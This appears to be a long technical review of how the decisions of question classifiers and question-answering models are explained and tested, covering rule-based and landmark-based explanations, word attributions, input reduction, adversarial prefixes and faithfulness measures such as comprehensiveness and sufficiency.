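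Because every step is a rule, Tayyar Madabushi and Lee can give the exact cause of an error. The program got 14 of the 500 test questions wrong. It labelled "What is the speed of light?" as a request for a definition because it treats "speed of light" as a single term and applies that label to "What is" followed by a term. For "What is the spirometer test?" it skipped "test", which can also be a verb, selected "spirometer" and chose the label for instruments. A word attribution might have highlighted "spirometer" but could not have shown why the program skipped "test".

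The accuracy figure needs some caution. Tayyar Madabushi and Lee wrote the rules from the training questions without looking at the test questions, but they regularly ran the program on the test set to check their progress, which would have let them keep whichever changes raised the score. The program also can't label a question that doesn't fit its template. Covering the test set takes just over 230 groups of words and ten special rules for ambiguous words, and the order in which the program checks the template's slots determines which rule applies. A person can follow any single decision, but because the rules interact, predicting how a new rule will affect other questions is harder than reading the rule.

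Tayyar Madabushi (2019), in *On the Integration of Conceptual Hierarchies with Deep Learning for Explainable Open-Domain Question Answering*, later used the labels to help a neural network choose among candidate answers. The combination beat the best earlier results by 3 to 5 points on a standard test set. The rules explain only the labels, so the network's choice of answer remains as hard to explain as before.

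A user can also correct a readable rule. *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning for Generating Linguistic Insights in Question Classification*, by Sevastjanova, El-Assady and colleagues, describes a system that separates information-seeking questions from other kinds, such as rhetorical questions, using CNN transcripts. A linguist labels a few questions at a time and marks the words that mattered, and the system turns these into rules that the linguist can edit or delete. In one trial, the linguist deleted a rule that consisted only of "proper noun", and the classifier began to find more of the information-seeking questions again.

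The rules were precise but missed many questions. In the more successful of two trials, the system was right about 82% of the questions it labelled as not seeking information, but it found only 41% of all such questions. For a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, the figures were 67% and 71%. One linguist took part in each trial, so these figures are rough.

### Learned clauses and weights

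Writing rules by hand is slow, and a Tsetlin machine learns them from labelled examples instead. Its rules are clauses, each of which lists words that must be present and words that must be absent. For example, a clause could be true of every question that contains "who" but neither "where" nor "many":

$$C = x_{\text{who}} \wedge \neg x_{\text{where}} \wedge \neg x_{\text{many}}$$

Half of the clauses for a class vote for it when they are true, and the other half vote against it. The classifier picks the class with the highest total.

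Nicolae, in *Question Classification using Interpretable Tsetlin Machine* (2021), trained a Tsetlin machine on the six coarse TREC labels and reported 87.2% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a support vector machine given the same input. The 87.2% is the highest accuracy the Tsetlin machine reached on the test questions during training. Its average was a little over 86%, so its real advantage is probably about one percentage point.

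Each clause is easy to read, but each class has 2,000 of them, or 12,000 in all, and a single clause contributes one vote. Showing a reader three clauses that were true of "Who killed Gandhi?" doesn't establish that those three determined the label.

The words in a clause can also mislead. Nicolae used a separate program to tag named entities, so "Who killed Gandhi?" gets the tag PERSON. The tag refers to Gandhi, the victim, not the answer. "When did Beethoven die?" also names a person, although it asks for a date. Someone who found PERSON in a clause for the human class could easily think it means the question asks for a person.

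Weights on ordinary words are another readable form. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, rewrote each word's embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of other words, drawn from a fixed set of 3,000, plus 11 grammatical features such as "plural noun". "Carbon", for instance, comes out as 0.79 times "nitrogen" plus 0.30 times "fossil" plus smaller amounts of "wood", "global" and others. The program finds the weights by minimizing

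$$\lVert v_D - v_S B \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert v_S \rVert_1$$

where $v_D$ is the original embedding, $B$ holds the embeddings of the 3,000 words, and $v_S$ is the list of weights. The first term keeps the sum close to the original. The second pushes most of the weights to zero, and a larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer of them.

Templeton then trained logistic regression on the new embeddings. This method multiplies each input by a learned coefficient and adds up the results, so a person can read the coefficients directly. With about 127 non-zero weights per word, the classifier reached 86.2% on the coarse labels, compared with 84.2% for the original embeddings. With about 20 per word, which is much easier to read, it reached 84.0%. The formula for the human class begins:

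$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = -77\,\text{wonder} + 66\,\text{organizations} + 54\,\text{companies} + 51\,\text{poet} + 49\,\text{songwriter} + \cdots$$

Most of the formula makes sense. "Organizations" and "companies" count in favour of the human class because it includes groups. But the largest coefficient belongs to "wonder", and the formula doesn't show why. The coefficient applies to a component of many words' embeddings that is only named after "wonder". Templeton found that this component is part of the embeddings of words such as "how" and "why" but not "who", and considers this probably noise. The names usually fit, though. When people had to pick the odd one out of five words, four of which scored highly on the same component, they succeeded 84% of the time if they saw the component's name and 80% if they did not. With the original embeddings, they succeeded 31% of the time.

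Le and Zuidema (2020), in *DoLFIn*, put a readable layer inside a neural network. The network assigns each word, in its context, a set of probabilities over 20 features whose meanings it learns for itself. The support that word $w$ in question $s$ gives to class $c$ is then

$$q(c \mid w, s) = \sum_{j} q(c \mid f_j)\,p(f_j \mid w, s)$$

where $p(f_j \mid w, s)$ is the probability that the network assigns to feature $f_j$ for that word, and $q(c \mid f_j)$ is how often the network chose class $c$ when feature $f_j$ was active. The convolutional version scored 92.1% on TREC, and an ordinary convolutional network scored 92.4%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

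For "How many bails are there in a cricket wicket?", the network correctly chose "number", which "many" supports with a score of 0.59, even though "how" supports "description" with a higher score, 0.71. The scores are hard to add up into a decision because half of the formula comes from counting. Le and Zuidema ran the network on held-out questions and recorded which labels went with which features, so $q(c \mid f_j)$ measures an association, not the weight that the final layers give to the feature. They also found no feature that strongly supports "abbreviation". The network seems to choose that label when all the features are absent, which highlighting words cannot show.

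None of these learned classifiers reaches the 94.8% accuracy that Xu and colleagues got from weighted word counts, which are fairly easy to inspect. The learned classifiers' scores are therefore little help in estimating how much accuracy a designer has to give up for readable reasons.

### Tracing a label back to stored questions

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for questions that fitted the pattern behind a label, but they couldn't show that the network had relied on those questions. Croce, Rossini and Basili (2018), in *Explaining non-linear Classifier Decisions within Kernel-based Deep Architectures*, designed a classifier that uses stored training questions as its input layer, so that a program can trace a label back to them. They tested it again in *Auditing Deep Learning processes through Kernel-based Explanatory Models* (2019).

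They picked 500 of the 5,452 training questions at random and called them landmarks. To classify a new question $x$, the program first measures how similar it is to every landmark, which gives 500 numbers:

$$\mathbf{c} = \bigl(K(x,\ell_1),\ K(x,\ell_2),\ \ldots,\ K(x,\ell_{500})\bigr)$$

The function $K$ is a tree kernel that compares the grammatical structure of two questions and gives partial credit for words with related meanings. It gives "What was FDR's dog's name?" and "What was J.F.K.'s wife's name?" a similarity of 0.97, although the first is labeled "entity" and the second "human".

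The program then multiplies the 500 numbers by a fixed matrix:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c}\,U S^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{where } W = U S U^{\top}$$

Here $W$ is the table of similarities between the landmarks. This step corrects for overlap, so that ten nearly identical landmarks don't count ten times. It also makes the dot product of two questions' vectors approximate their similarity under the kernel. An ordinary network with one hidden layer takes the corrected vector and chooses one of the six coarse labels. It correctly classified 92.6% of the test questions in the 2018 paper and 93.6% in the 2019 paper.

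The network receives only the question's similarities to the landmarks, never its words. Tracing a label backwards therefore ends at the landmarks. The method that Croce and colleagues use for this is layer-wise relevance propagation, which Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze also used to score word sequences. It starts with the network's output for a label and divides that amount among the neurons one layer earlier, then repeats the division until it reaches the input. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the share that goes to neuron $i$ in the layer before is

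$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$$

where $x_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of everything that $j$ receives. The relevance of neuron $i$ is the sum of the shares it gets from all the neurons it feeds.

Suppose three neurons contribute 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2 to neuron $j$, for a total of 0.8, and $j$ has a relevance of 0.4. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, their shares of that relevance are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. The small constant $\varepsilon$ matters when large contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 5.0 and −4.9 and the relevance is 1, the shares without $\varepsilon$ are 50 and −49. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 reduces them to 25 and −24.5, but they then add up to 0.5 instead of 1. The final scores therefore add up only approximately to the output.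 The method also violates implementation invariance.

Each landmark gets a score, positive if it counted towards the label and negative if it counted against it. The program takes the landmarks with the five highest positive scores and the five lowest negative ones. To support a label, it keeps the positive landmarks that have the same label and the negative landmarks that have a different one, then fills in a template. For "Where is the Mall of the America?", the output is the question, followed by "refers to a LOCATION since it recalls me of" and the landmark "What town was the setting for The Music Man?". The two questions share almost no words, but a person can easily understand the comparison. If no landmark passes the filter, the program gives the label without a reason.

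### What a landmark can explain

The network classifies a new question by measuring its similarity to 500 fixed landmarks and turning those similarities into a label, which it learned to do from the whole training set. It doesn't use the landmarks' own labels in this step, although the phrase "recalls me of" suggests that it remembered an earlier case and copied its label. Giving the question about *The Music Man* a different label before training might not have changed how the network classified the question about the Mall of America. Another training question may have influenced the network more, but only landmarks can appear in the explanation, and they make up about one in eleven of the training questions.

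The filter can also make the network's reasons look better than they are. If questions about people had the highest scores in favour of "location", the program would drop them without the reader knowing and show a location question from further down the list.

The filter weakens one of the arguments for the method. The explanation for the question about FDR's dog mentions "What is the name of David Letterman's dog?", while the one for the question about J.F.K.'s wife mentions "What was Darth Vader's son named?". Croce and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the explanations depend on what the network has learned and not just on how similar the texts are. The filter would have produced different landmarks for these two questions anyway, because it lets only entity questions support the first label and only questions about people support the second.

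### Asking people to judge the explanations

Croce and colleagues compared three styles of explanation in 2018. One style cites a single similar landmark, another cites several, and the contrastive style adds a dissimilar landmark as a reason against another label. Three annotators rated 300 explanations, 100 in each style. Half of the explanations supported wrong labels, and the annotators did not know which ones.

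The researchers converted each rating into a probability that the label was correct: 0.95 for "very good", 0.8 for "good", 0.5 for "weak", 0.2 for "bad" and 0.05 for "incoherent". They calculated the information gain, which is how far the rating moves an initial probability towards the truth, in bits. Starting from even odds, a rating of "very good" gains $\log_2(0.95/0.5) = 0.93$ bits if the label is correct and loses 0.93 if it is wrong. Relative information gain is the average gain divided by the initial uncertainty, which is 1 bit here, so the highest possible score is 0.93. An annotator who used only "good" and "bad" would have to be right about 90% of the time to score 0.548.

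The 2019 measure is simpler. "Very good" and "good" count as accepting the label, and any other rating counts as rejecting it. Audit accuracy is the share of these decisions that are right:

$$\text{audit accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct labels accepted} + \text{wrong labels rejected}}{\text{all explanations judged}}$$

Three annotators again judged 300 explanations, with correct and wrong labels in equal numbers, so guessing would give 50%.

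| Style of explanation | Relative information gain, 2018 | Audit accuracy, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One similar landmark | 0.548 | 89.3% |
| Several similar landmarks | 0.514 | 84.7% |
| One similar and one dissimilar landmark | 0.576 | 86.3% |

There is little reason to prefer any of the styles. The audit accuracies correspond to 268, 254 and 259 correct decisions out of 300, and the best style in 2018 was not the best in 2019. The style that mentions several landmarks came last for questions both times, but first in the 2019 audit of a second task, labelling the parts of commands to a robot.

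With all three styles, the annotators were good at telling correct labels from wrong ones, but it is less clear that the landmarks helped them do it. Every explanation repeats the question and the predicted label, so an annotator who speaks English can often check the label directly. In one case from 2018, the classifier labelled "Mexican pesos are worth what in U.S. dollars?" as a request for a description, and the explanation compared it to "What is the Bernoulli Principle?". All three annotators rated this incoherent, but they would surely have rejected the label without any landmark. Croce and colleagues asked annotators to judge only the explanation, but an obvious mistake is hard to ignore. Neither paper reports results from a second group that saw only the question and the label, which would have shown how much the landmarks added. User studies of question answering need the same comparison.

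The audit doesn't test whether relevance propagation found the right landmarks either. When a label is wrong, almost any question with that label will look out of place next to the input, so a landmark chosen at random from the predicted class might have done nearly as well. Neither paper reports a more direct test of faithfulness, which would set the similarity to the chosen landmark to zero and check whether the network's confidence falls more than when the same is done to a random landmark.

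Croce and colleagues suggest that people's judgments could improve a system's overall accuracy. Whether they would depends on how many of the system's labels are wrong. Suppose that people accept 89.3% of correct labels and reject 89.3% of wrong ones, and that the classifier is right 93.6% of the time, as it was on the test set. Out of 1,000 questions, people would reject 57 of the 64 wrong labels but also 100 of the 936 correct ones, so nearly two thirds of their rejections would be mistakes.

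Sometimes a convincing explanation supports a wrong label. The classifier labelled "What is the sales tax in Minnesota?" as a request for a number because it resembled "What is the population of Mozambique?", and rejected "entity" because it did not resemble "What is a fear of slime?". The label in the data set is "entity". Croce and colleagues call the explanation convincing but incorrect, and attribute the error to a lack of context, since the question could be asking what the tax is or how high it is. Most people who ask it probably want the rate, so the data set's label seems at least as doubtful as the classifier's.

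The audit assumes that correct labels should come with convincing explanations and wrong labels with poor ones. Faithful explanations need not fit this pattern, because a network can make a reasonable mistake or reach a correct label for a silly reason. If the question about Mozambique did push the network towards "number", the explanation was faithful, but an annotator who found it convincing would still have lowered the audit accuracy.

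## Which words of the question does a question-answering model use?

A question classifier takes only the question as input, while a question-answering model also takes a context. Sometimes the context alone is enough to produce the right answer. In 2018, two groups of researchers found that the question-answering models of the time made little use of most words in many questions. One group also used its findings to test the attributions themselves, which the work on question classifiers mostly did not do. Current language models seem to rely on more of the question, although the evidence comes from different tests.

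### From a label to an answer

Word attribution scores how much each word contributes to a number. For a question classifier, that number is the confidence in a label, but an answer may involve several numbers. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) applies integrated gradients to three models with different outputs. One, an image model, chooses among the 3,000 most common answers in its training data, so each answer is in effect a label. Another, the table model Neural Programmer, builds a four-step program. Each step selects an operation, such as "max", and a column, and each selection gets its own set of word scores.

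Their third model selects a span from a passage. Such models usually compute one probability for where the span starts and another for where it ends. If the answer is "Matt Monro", the choice of "Matt" as the first word can have a different explanation from the choice of "Monro" as the last.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The log-probability of an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is

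$$\log P(y \mid q, c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid q, c, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the question and $c$ is the context. The integrated gradients of a sum are the sums of the integrated gradients of its parts, so a program can explain the whole answer or any token in it. Both choices have drawbacks. Once the model has written "Matt", "Monro" is nearly certain whatever the question was, so the question's words get almost no credit for the second token. The score for the whole answer depends on its wording as well as its content, and "The singer was Matt Monro" would get different word scores from "Matt Monro".

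The baseline also needs a decision. Mudrakarta and colleagues replace the question with padding, the filler that a network receives when a text is too short, and leave the context as it is. The scores of the question's words then add up to

$$F(q, c) - F(\varnothing, c)$$

where $F$ is the model's confidence in its answer and $\varnothing$ is the empty question. Suppose that a model's confidence in "yellow" is 0.02 with neither a question nor an image, 0.50 with a picture of a yellow flower and no question, and 0.80 with both. If the baseline keeps the picture, the words share 0.30. If the baseline blanks the picture too, the words and the pixels share 0.78, and the score of a word no longer shows what it added for someone already looking at that picture.

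A drawback of keeping the context is that the word scores leave out the 0.48 that came from the picture alone. Mudrakarta and colleagues also skipped every image question that the model answered the same way when the question was empty, because there was no change of answer to explain. In those cases the model depended on the question least.

### Questions about images

The image model answered 61.1% of the questions in its validation set correctly. For example, it correctly answered "very" to "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?". Only a few words, including "how" and "bricks", had high scores, so Mudrakarta and colleagues changed some of the others. The model still answered "very" when they asked how spherical the bricks were and when they asked "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building?".

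An overstability test measures the problem across the whole data set. It ranks words by how often each one has the highest attribution in a question, deletes all words from all questions, and then restores them in order of rank. With only "color" restored, the model reached more than half of its original accuracy. The next words in the ranking were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how".

Most of the accuracy in the "color" result came from the image, or from a tendency to give common answers. With every question empty, the model still got about 27% of the answers right, which is 44.3% of its original accuracy. Half of the original accuracy is about 31%, so "color" need only have added three or four percentage points.

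Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the model used generic words to determine the type of answer, then chose among the few answers of that type that suited the image. If so, the model had learned a rough question classifier. Loginova and Neumann, in *An Interactive Web-Interface for Visualizing the Inner Workings*, similarly noticed that a different answering model often reacted to phrases such as "how much", but they based this only on inspecting heatmaps.

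The nouns in a question had surprisingly little effect on the model's answers. When Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun, such as "childhood" or "tweet", the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

### Questions about tables

Neural Programmer answered 33.5% of its validation questions correctly. It kept over half of that accuracy when every part of the question was removed except the words "many", "number", "after" and "total" and a marker for words that also occur in the table. The model also received separate information about which column names matched the question.

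Attributing each operation separately revealed an error that did not show in the answers. For the question "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the model chose the operation "first", which takes the first row. This gave the right answer only because the table happened to list nations in order of their medals. With the same table and an empty question, the model chose "max" at this step.

The model switched from "max" to "first" because of the word "gold", with a score of 0.98, and the information about matching columns, with a score of 1.96. "Most", which should call for a maximum, counted against "first" with a score of −0.62, but the other two outweighed it. A highlight on "gold" would have looked reasonable to anyone who saw only the question and the answer, since the model does need to find the gold column. The problem is that "gold" also affected the choice of operation.

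Mudrakarta and colleagues then measured how often such shortcuts mattered. Accuracy fell to 23% on altered tables that earlier researchers had made. Deleting words such as "a", "at" and "the" from the questions reduced it to 28.5%, because some of these words triggered operations. For example, the model selected an operation in "what ethnicity is at the top?" because of "at", and it answered incorrectly when that word was deleted. About 36.9% of the operations the model selected were the same as those it selected for an empty question.

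### Testing the attributions with prefixes

If a model relies on generic words, adding more of them should lower its accuracy. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote phrases that add nothing to a question's meaning but contain words with high attributions. They also wrote control phrases from words with low attributions. The table shows each model's accuracy with a phrase placed before every question.

| Phrase | Attribution of its words | Image model | Table model |
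|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | | 61.1% | 33.5% |
| in not a lot of words | High | 35.5% | 20.6% |
| in not many words | High | 32.5% | 15.6% |
| what is the answer to | High | 31.7% | |
| if its all the same | High | | 21.8% |
| one way or another | High | | 23.5% |
| tell me | Low | 51.3% | |
| answer this | Low | 55.7% | |
| answer this for me | Low | 49.8% | |
| please answer | Low | | 32.3% |
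| do you know | Low | | 31.2% |

Mudrakarta and colleagues also combined the attacks, counting a question as correctly answered only if the model answered it correctly under every attack. The three high-attribution prefixes together reduced the image model's accuracy from 61.1% to 19%, while the three controls reduced it to 46.9%. The researchers also tested the table model with phrases placed after the question. Together, the high-attribution phrases reduced that model's accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while the controls reduced it to 27.1%.

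The control phrases make this a test of the attributions. Any added phrase makes a question longer and less like the training data, which could lower accuracy by itself. But if the word scores were meaningless, the attack and control phrases should lower accuracy by about the same amount. The attack phrases are longer on average, but "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words, and the image model scored 32.5% with the first and 49.8% with the second. The combined figures for the table model are less comparable, because there were four attack phrases and only two controls. Even so, the mildest attack in the table lowered accuracy more than either control.

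This is good evidence that words with high scores across many questions strongly influence these models. It is weaker evidence that the scores for any single question are accurate. It also isn't evidence that integrated gradients works better than other methods, since leave-one-out might also have picked out "many" and "not", and the same prefixes would then have confirmed its results.

Mudrakarta and colleagues used attributions to predict which attacks would work on the passage model. Jia and Liang had shown in 2017 that adding a sentence to a passage can fool a model even if the sentence doesn't answer the question. For the question "Where according to gross state product does Victoria rank in Australia?", adding "According to net state product, Adelaide ranks 7 in New Zealand." did not fool the model. "Australia" was an important word for the model, and a version of the added sentence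 that ended in "Australia" did fool it.

They checked this on 1,000 attacks, of which 508 had worked. When the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that had a high attribution in the question, 37% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 60% of the rest. The attributions therefore had some predictive value, but a sentence that contains the important words will usually share more words with the question overall, and this overall resemblance may explain the difference. Splitting the attacks by whether they lacked a *low*-attribution noun would have helped to separate these explanations. Another problem is that in three of the five rewritten examples the paper shows, including the one about Australia, the researchers also moved the sentence to the start of the passage.

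### Deleting words until the answer changes

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied the question words that seemed not to matter. Their method, input reduction, scores every word in the question with a fast approximation of leave-one-out, deletes the lowest-scoring word, and repeats both steps as long as the model's answer stays exactly the same. The passage or image is left unchanged. A more thorough version tries several deletion orders to find the shortest question that still produces the same answer.

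In one passage, John Jacob Astor IV gives Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on experiments in Colorado Springs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did", the model still selected "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions were reduced to an average of 2.27 words on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about passages, and 2.30 words for questions about images.

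The reduced questions were of little use to people. On SQuAD, crowd workers scored 80.6 with the original questions and 31.7 with the reduced ones, on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. When Feng and colleagues asked workers to choose between a reduced question and one that kept random words, the workers chose the reduced one only 53.7% of the time.

The fault could lie with the model, the attribution method or the altered input. Feng and colleagues mostly blame the model, and their best example is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?". The passage says where both the Broncos and their opponents, the Panthers, practised. "Broncos" was the first word removed, and the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9, although no reader could now tell which team the question was about. Leave-one-out had correctly indicated that the model made little use of the word.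 But the shortened question, "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?", is ungrammatical. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would have been a cleaner test, because a model that still selected the Broncos' practice site would be giving a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

The reduced question "did" is much weaker evidence against the model, because nobody had trained it to be unsure about fragments, and its confidence on a fragment doesn't show how it reads a complete question. Feng and colleagues then trained it to be uncertain about reduced questions while also training it to answer ordinary ones. Afterwards, the shortest version of the Tesla question that kept the answer was "spend Astor money on?", and the average length of these shortest versions on SQuAD rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words. Accuracy on complete questions hardly changed, rising from 77.4% to 78.0%. This suggests that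 much of the strange behaviour was specific to fragments, though the extra training could also have changed how the model read complete questions without affecting its accuracy.

The attribution method also causes confusion, because a score applies only to the exact text for which the program computed it. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, a single deletion changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. The last remaining word may not have mattered much in the original question, so "did" does not explain the original answer. The search looks for any fragment that produces the same output, and there may be many such fragments when a passage has one obvious candidate answer.

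So the Broncos example counts against the model, as do the questions about spherical bricks, which are at least grammatical. The one-word questions mainly show how a model can behave when given text that no user would write, a problem that also affects tests of highlights.

### Do language models need the whole question?

These were all small networks, each trained for a single task. The closest work on current language models deletes parts of a prompt or removes the question from a multiple-choice test.

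Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, shortened the questions they gave to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their mildest filter removes articles, prepositions and other small words. Stricter filters keep only nouns, verbs and numbers, then only nouns and numbers, and finally only the first 15 of those. Accuracy fell as the filters became stricter, in the worst cases to single digits. Even with the mildest filter, three of the four commercial models wrote answers 10 to 18 tokens longer on average.

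The two procedures delete different words, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 2018 one. Feng and colleagues searched for words that a model could do without, whereas these filters follow a fixed rule. The second filter would reduce the question about the Broncos to "did Broncos practice Super Bowl", which keeps the word that the 2018 model ignored and drops "where", which any good model needs. The filters also apply to the user's whole message, so some of the lost accuracy may come from damage to a passage or the answer choices.

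*Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) uses a method closer to input reduction, deleting tokens from extracts of ordinary text for as long as a language model continues the text in the same way. It could shorten more than 99.5% of the extracts, by an average of 23.8 tokens. The most dispensable tokens were common function words and punctuation, and the last token mattered most by far. *FrugalPrompt* (2025) uses token attributions to decide what to cut, and reports that most models performed as well on four tasks with prompts that were 20% shorter. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removed an average of 65% of the characters from prompts that contained worked examples while preserving the content of the output, and more could be cut for larger models. These results are less worrying than the reduction of a question to "did", because people can also follow a question without "the", and worked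 examples often repeat one another.

In a multiple-choice test, researchers can remove the whole question and give the model only the answer choices. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four language models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter, in one case by 33 percentage points.

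Some of this comes from how people, or other language models, write the choices. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right choice without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, up from 23% before this training, where guessing among ten choices gives 10%. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, it scored 51% without the question or the image. The 41% therefore measures how much the choices give away, but Chandak and colleagues note that a model does not necessarily use such clues when it also has the question.

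In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested 12 language models on 820 questions assembled to expose models that rely too much on the choices. None of the models showed this reliance when given both the question and the choices. A model that can answer without the question does not necessarily ignore it when it is there. Similarly, the 2018 image model's accuracy with empty questions showed how often it could answer correctly from the image alone. The evidence that it ignored words came from the altered questions, such as the one about spherical bricks.

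Newer models can still do well without the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, report that GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, from the choices alone. They also read three other models' reasoning in this setting and found some of it shallow. One question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the choices are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers changed "car engine" to "gas stove", the model chose the glass bottle.

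More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, when a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the original's meaning 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% if it chose a wrong one. A model that reconstructs the question is still using it in a sense, and there is no sign that the 2018 models could do anything similar. However, written reasoning may not reflect how a model produced its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence.

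In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) studied questions about video and removed the context instead. Across six benchmarks, Gemini 3.6 Flash kept an average of 51% of its accuracy without the video. On NExT-QA, it scored 86.7% with the video and 40.3% without it, where guessing would give 20%. When Piercy and colleagues removed the question, they also removed the choices, so the model had to name a letter without knowing what any of the letters stood for. Its accuracy fell to roughly chance. The 2018 image model always had its 3,000 possible answers, so this result doesn't show that Gemini needs the question more than that model did. A fair comparison would keep the video and the choices and hide only the question.

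The benchmarks have changed less than the models, since a model can still answer many of the questions from part of the input. The models seem to have improved, because they lose accuracy when content words are deleted and use the question when they have it. Deleting words can't show by itself which words a model uses, because the model may fill in a missing word from the rest of the text. A closer repeat of the 2018 work would replace "symmetrical" with "spherical", or attach a phrase made of high-scoring words, and check whether a current model changes its answer only when it should.

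## How is the faithfulness of a highlight measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Mudrakarta and colleagues tested word scores over a whole data set by adding prefixes to questions. To test the highlight for a single answer, researchers usually delete either the highlighted text or everything else, then measure the change in the model's confidence. Both deletions are easy, but they can rank the same highlights in opposite orders, and both produce text that the model may never have learned to handle. Researchers have proposed several remedies and alternatives, but these often disagree as well.

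### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put the two measures into the form that most later papers use. If $x$ is the input, $r$ is the highlight and $m(x)_j$ is the model's confidence in its original answer $j$, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the highlight.

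Suppose a model is asked who sang the theme song from *From Russia with Love*. Its confidence in "Matt Monro" is 0.90 with the whole passage, and the highlight is the clause that names him as the singer. Without the clause, confidence falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only the question and the clause, confidence is 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10.

Confusingly, a good highlight has a high comprehensiveness score but a low sufficiency score. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) gives the correct formulas but swaps the descriptions of the two measures, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) also calls comprehensiveness "sensitivity". Either score can be negative if the model becomes more confident after the deletion.

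Now suppose a later sentence in the passage reads "The vocals are by Matt Monro." Deleting the highlighted clause lowers the model's confidence only to 0.88, so comprehensiveness is 0.02 and the clause seems irrelevant. But the model may have taken its answer from that clause and used the later sentence only when the clause was missing, in which case the highlight was faithful. Leave-one-out has the same weakness when two words in a question give the same information. If the model instead used both sentences from the start, the highlight is incomplete and should get a low score. Comprehensiveness can't distinguish these two cases.

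The two measures can disagree on the same passage. Suppose the film's title appears only once, in the first sentence. Removing the title leaves the model unable to identify which song the passage is about, and its confidence falls to 0.40. When the model is given only the title, the input doesn't include the singer's name, and its confidence is 0.05.

| Highlight | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
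|---|---|---|
| The clause that names the singer | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| The film's title | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The model needs the title but can't answer from it alone, so the title scores better on comprehensiveness. The clause scores better on sufficiency because the model can answer from it alone, although it can also answer without it.

DeYoung and colleagues also used these measures to compare methods that score every word. They turned the scores into highlights by taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and averaged the results. One of the methods uses attention weights, which determine how much each word's representation contributes to the next step of a network's calculation. The table shows the results for yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles (BoolQ), questions that require information from several sentences (MultiRC) and multiple-choice questions about common sense (CoS-E).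 Comprehensiveness comes first in each pair of numbers.

| Method | BoolQ | MultiRC | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.080 / 0.217 |
| Gradient | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.124 / 0.226 |
| LIME | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.223 / 0.143 |
| Random scores | 0.000 / 0.005 | 0.029 / 0.081 | 0.072 / 0.224 |

Attention weights did little better than random scores on comprehensiveness, although they matched human highlights better than the other methods did. LIME scored clearly best on comprehensiveness, but it also works by deleting words, so the test mostly repeats LIME's own procedure.

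On BoolQ, random highlights scored better on sufficiency than highlights based on attention or the gradient. The BoolQ model was poor, scoring 0.471 out of a possible 1. *Explanation Bias is a Product* predicts that these metrics will work poorly on such models, because if a model doesn't rely on particular words, there is little for a faithful highlight to mark.

### Text unlike the training data

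Both measures have the same problem as leave-one-out, in that the model's confidence may drop partly because the altered text is strange. Hooker and colleagues raised the same objection in their work on images.

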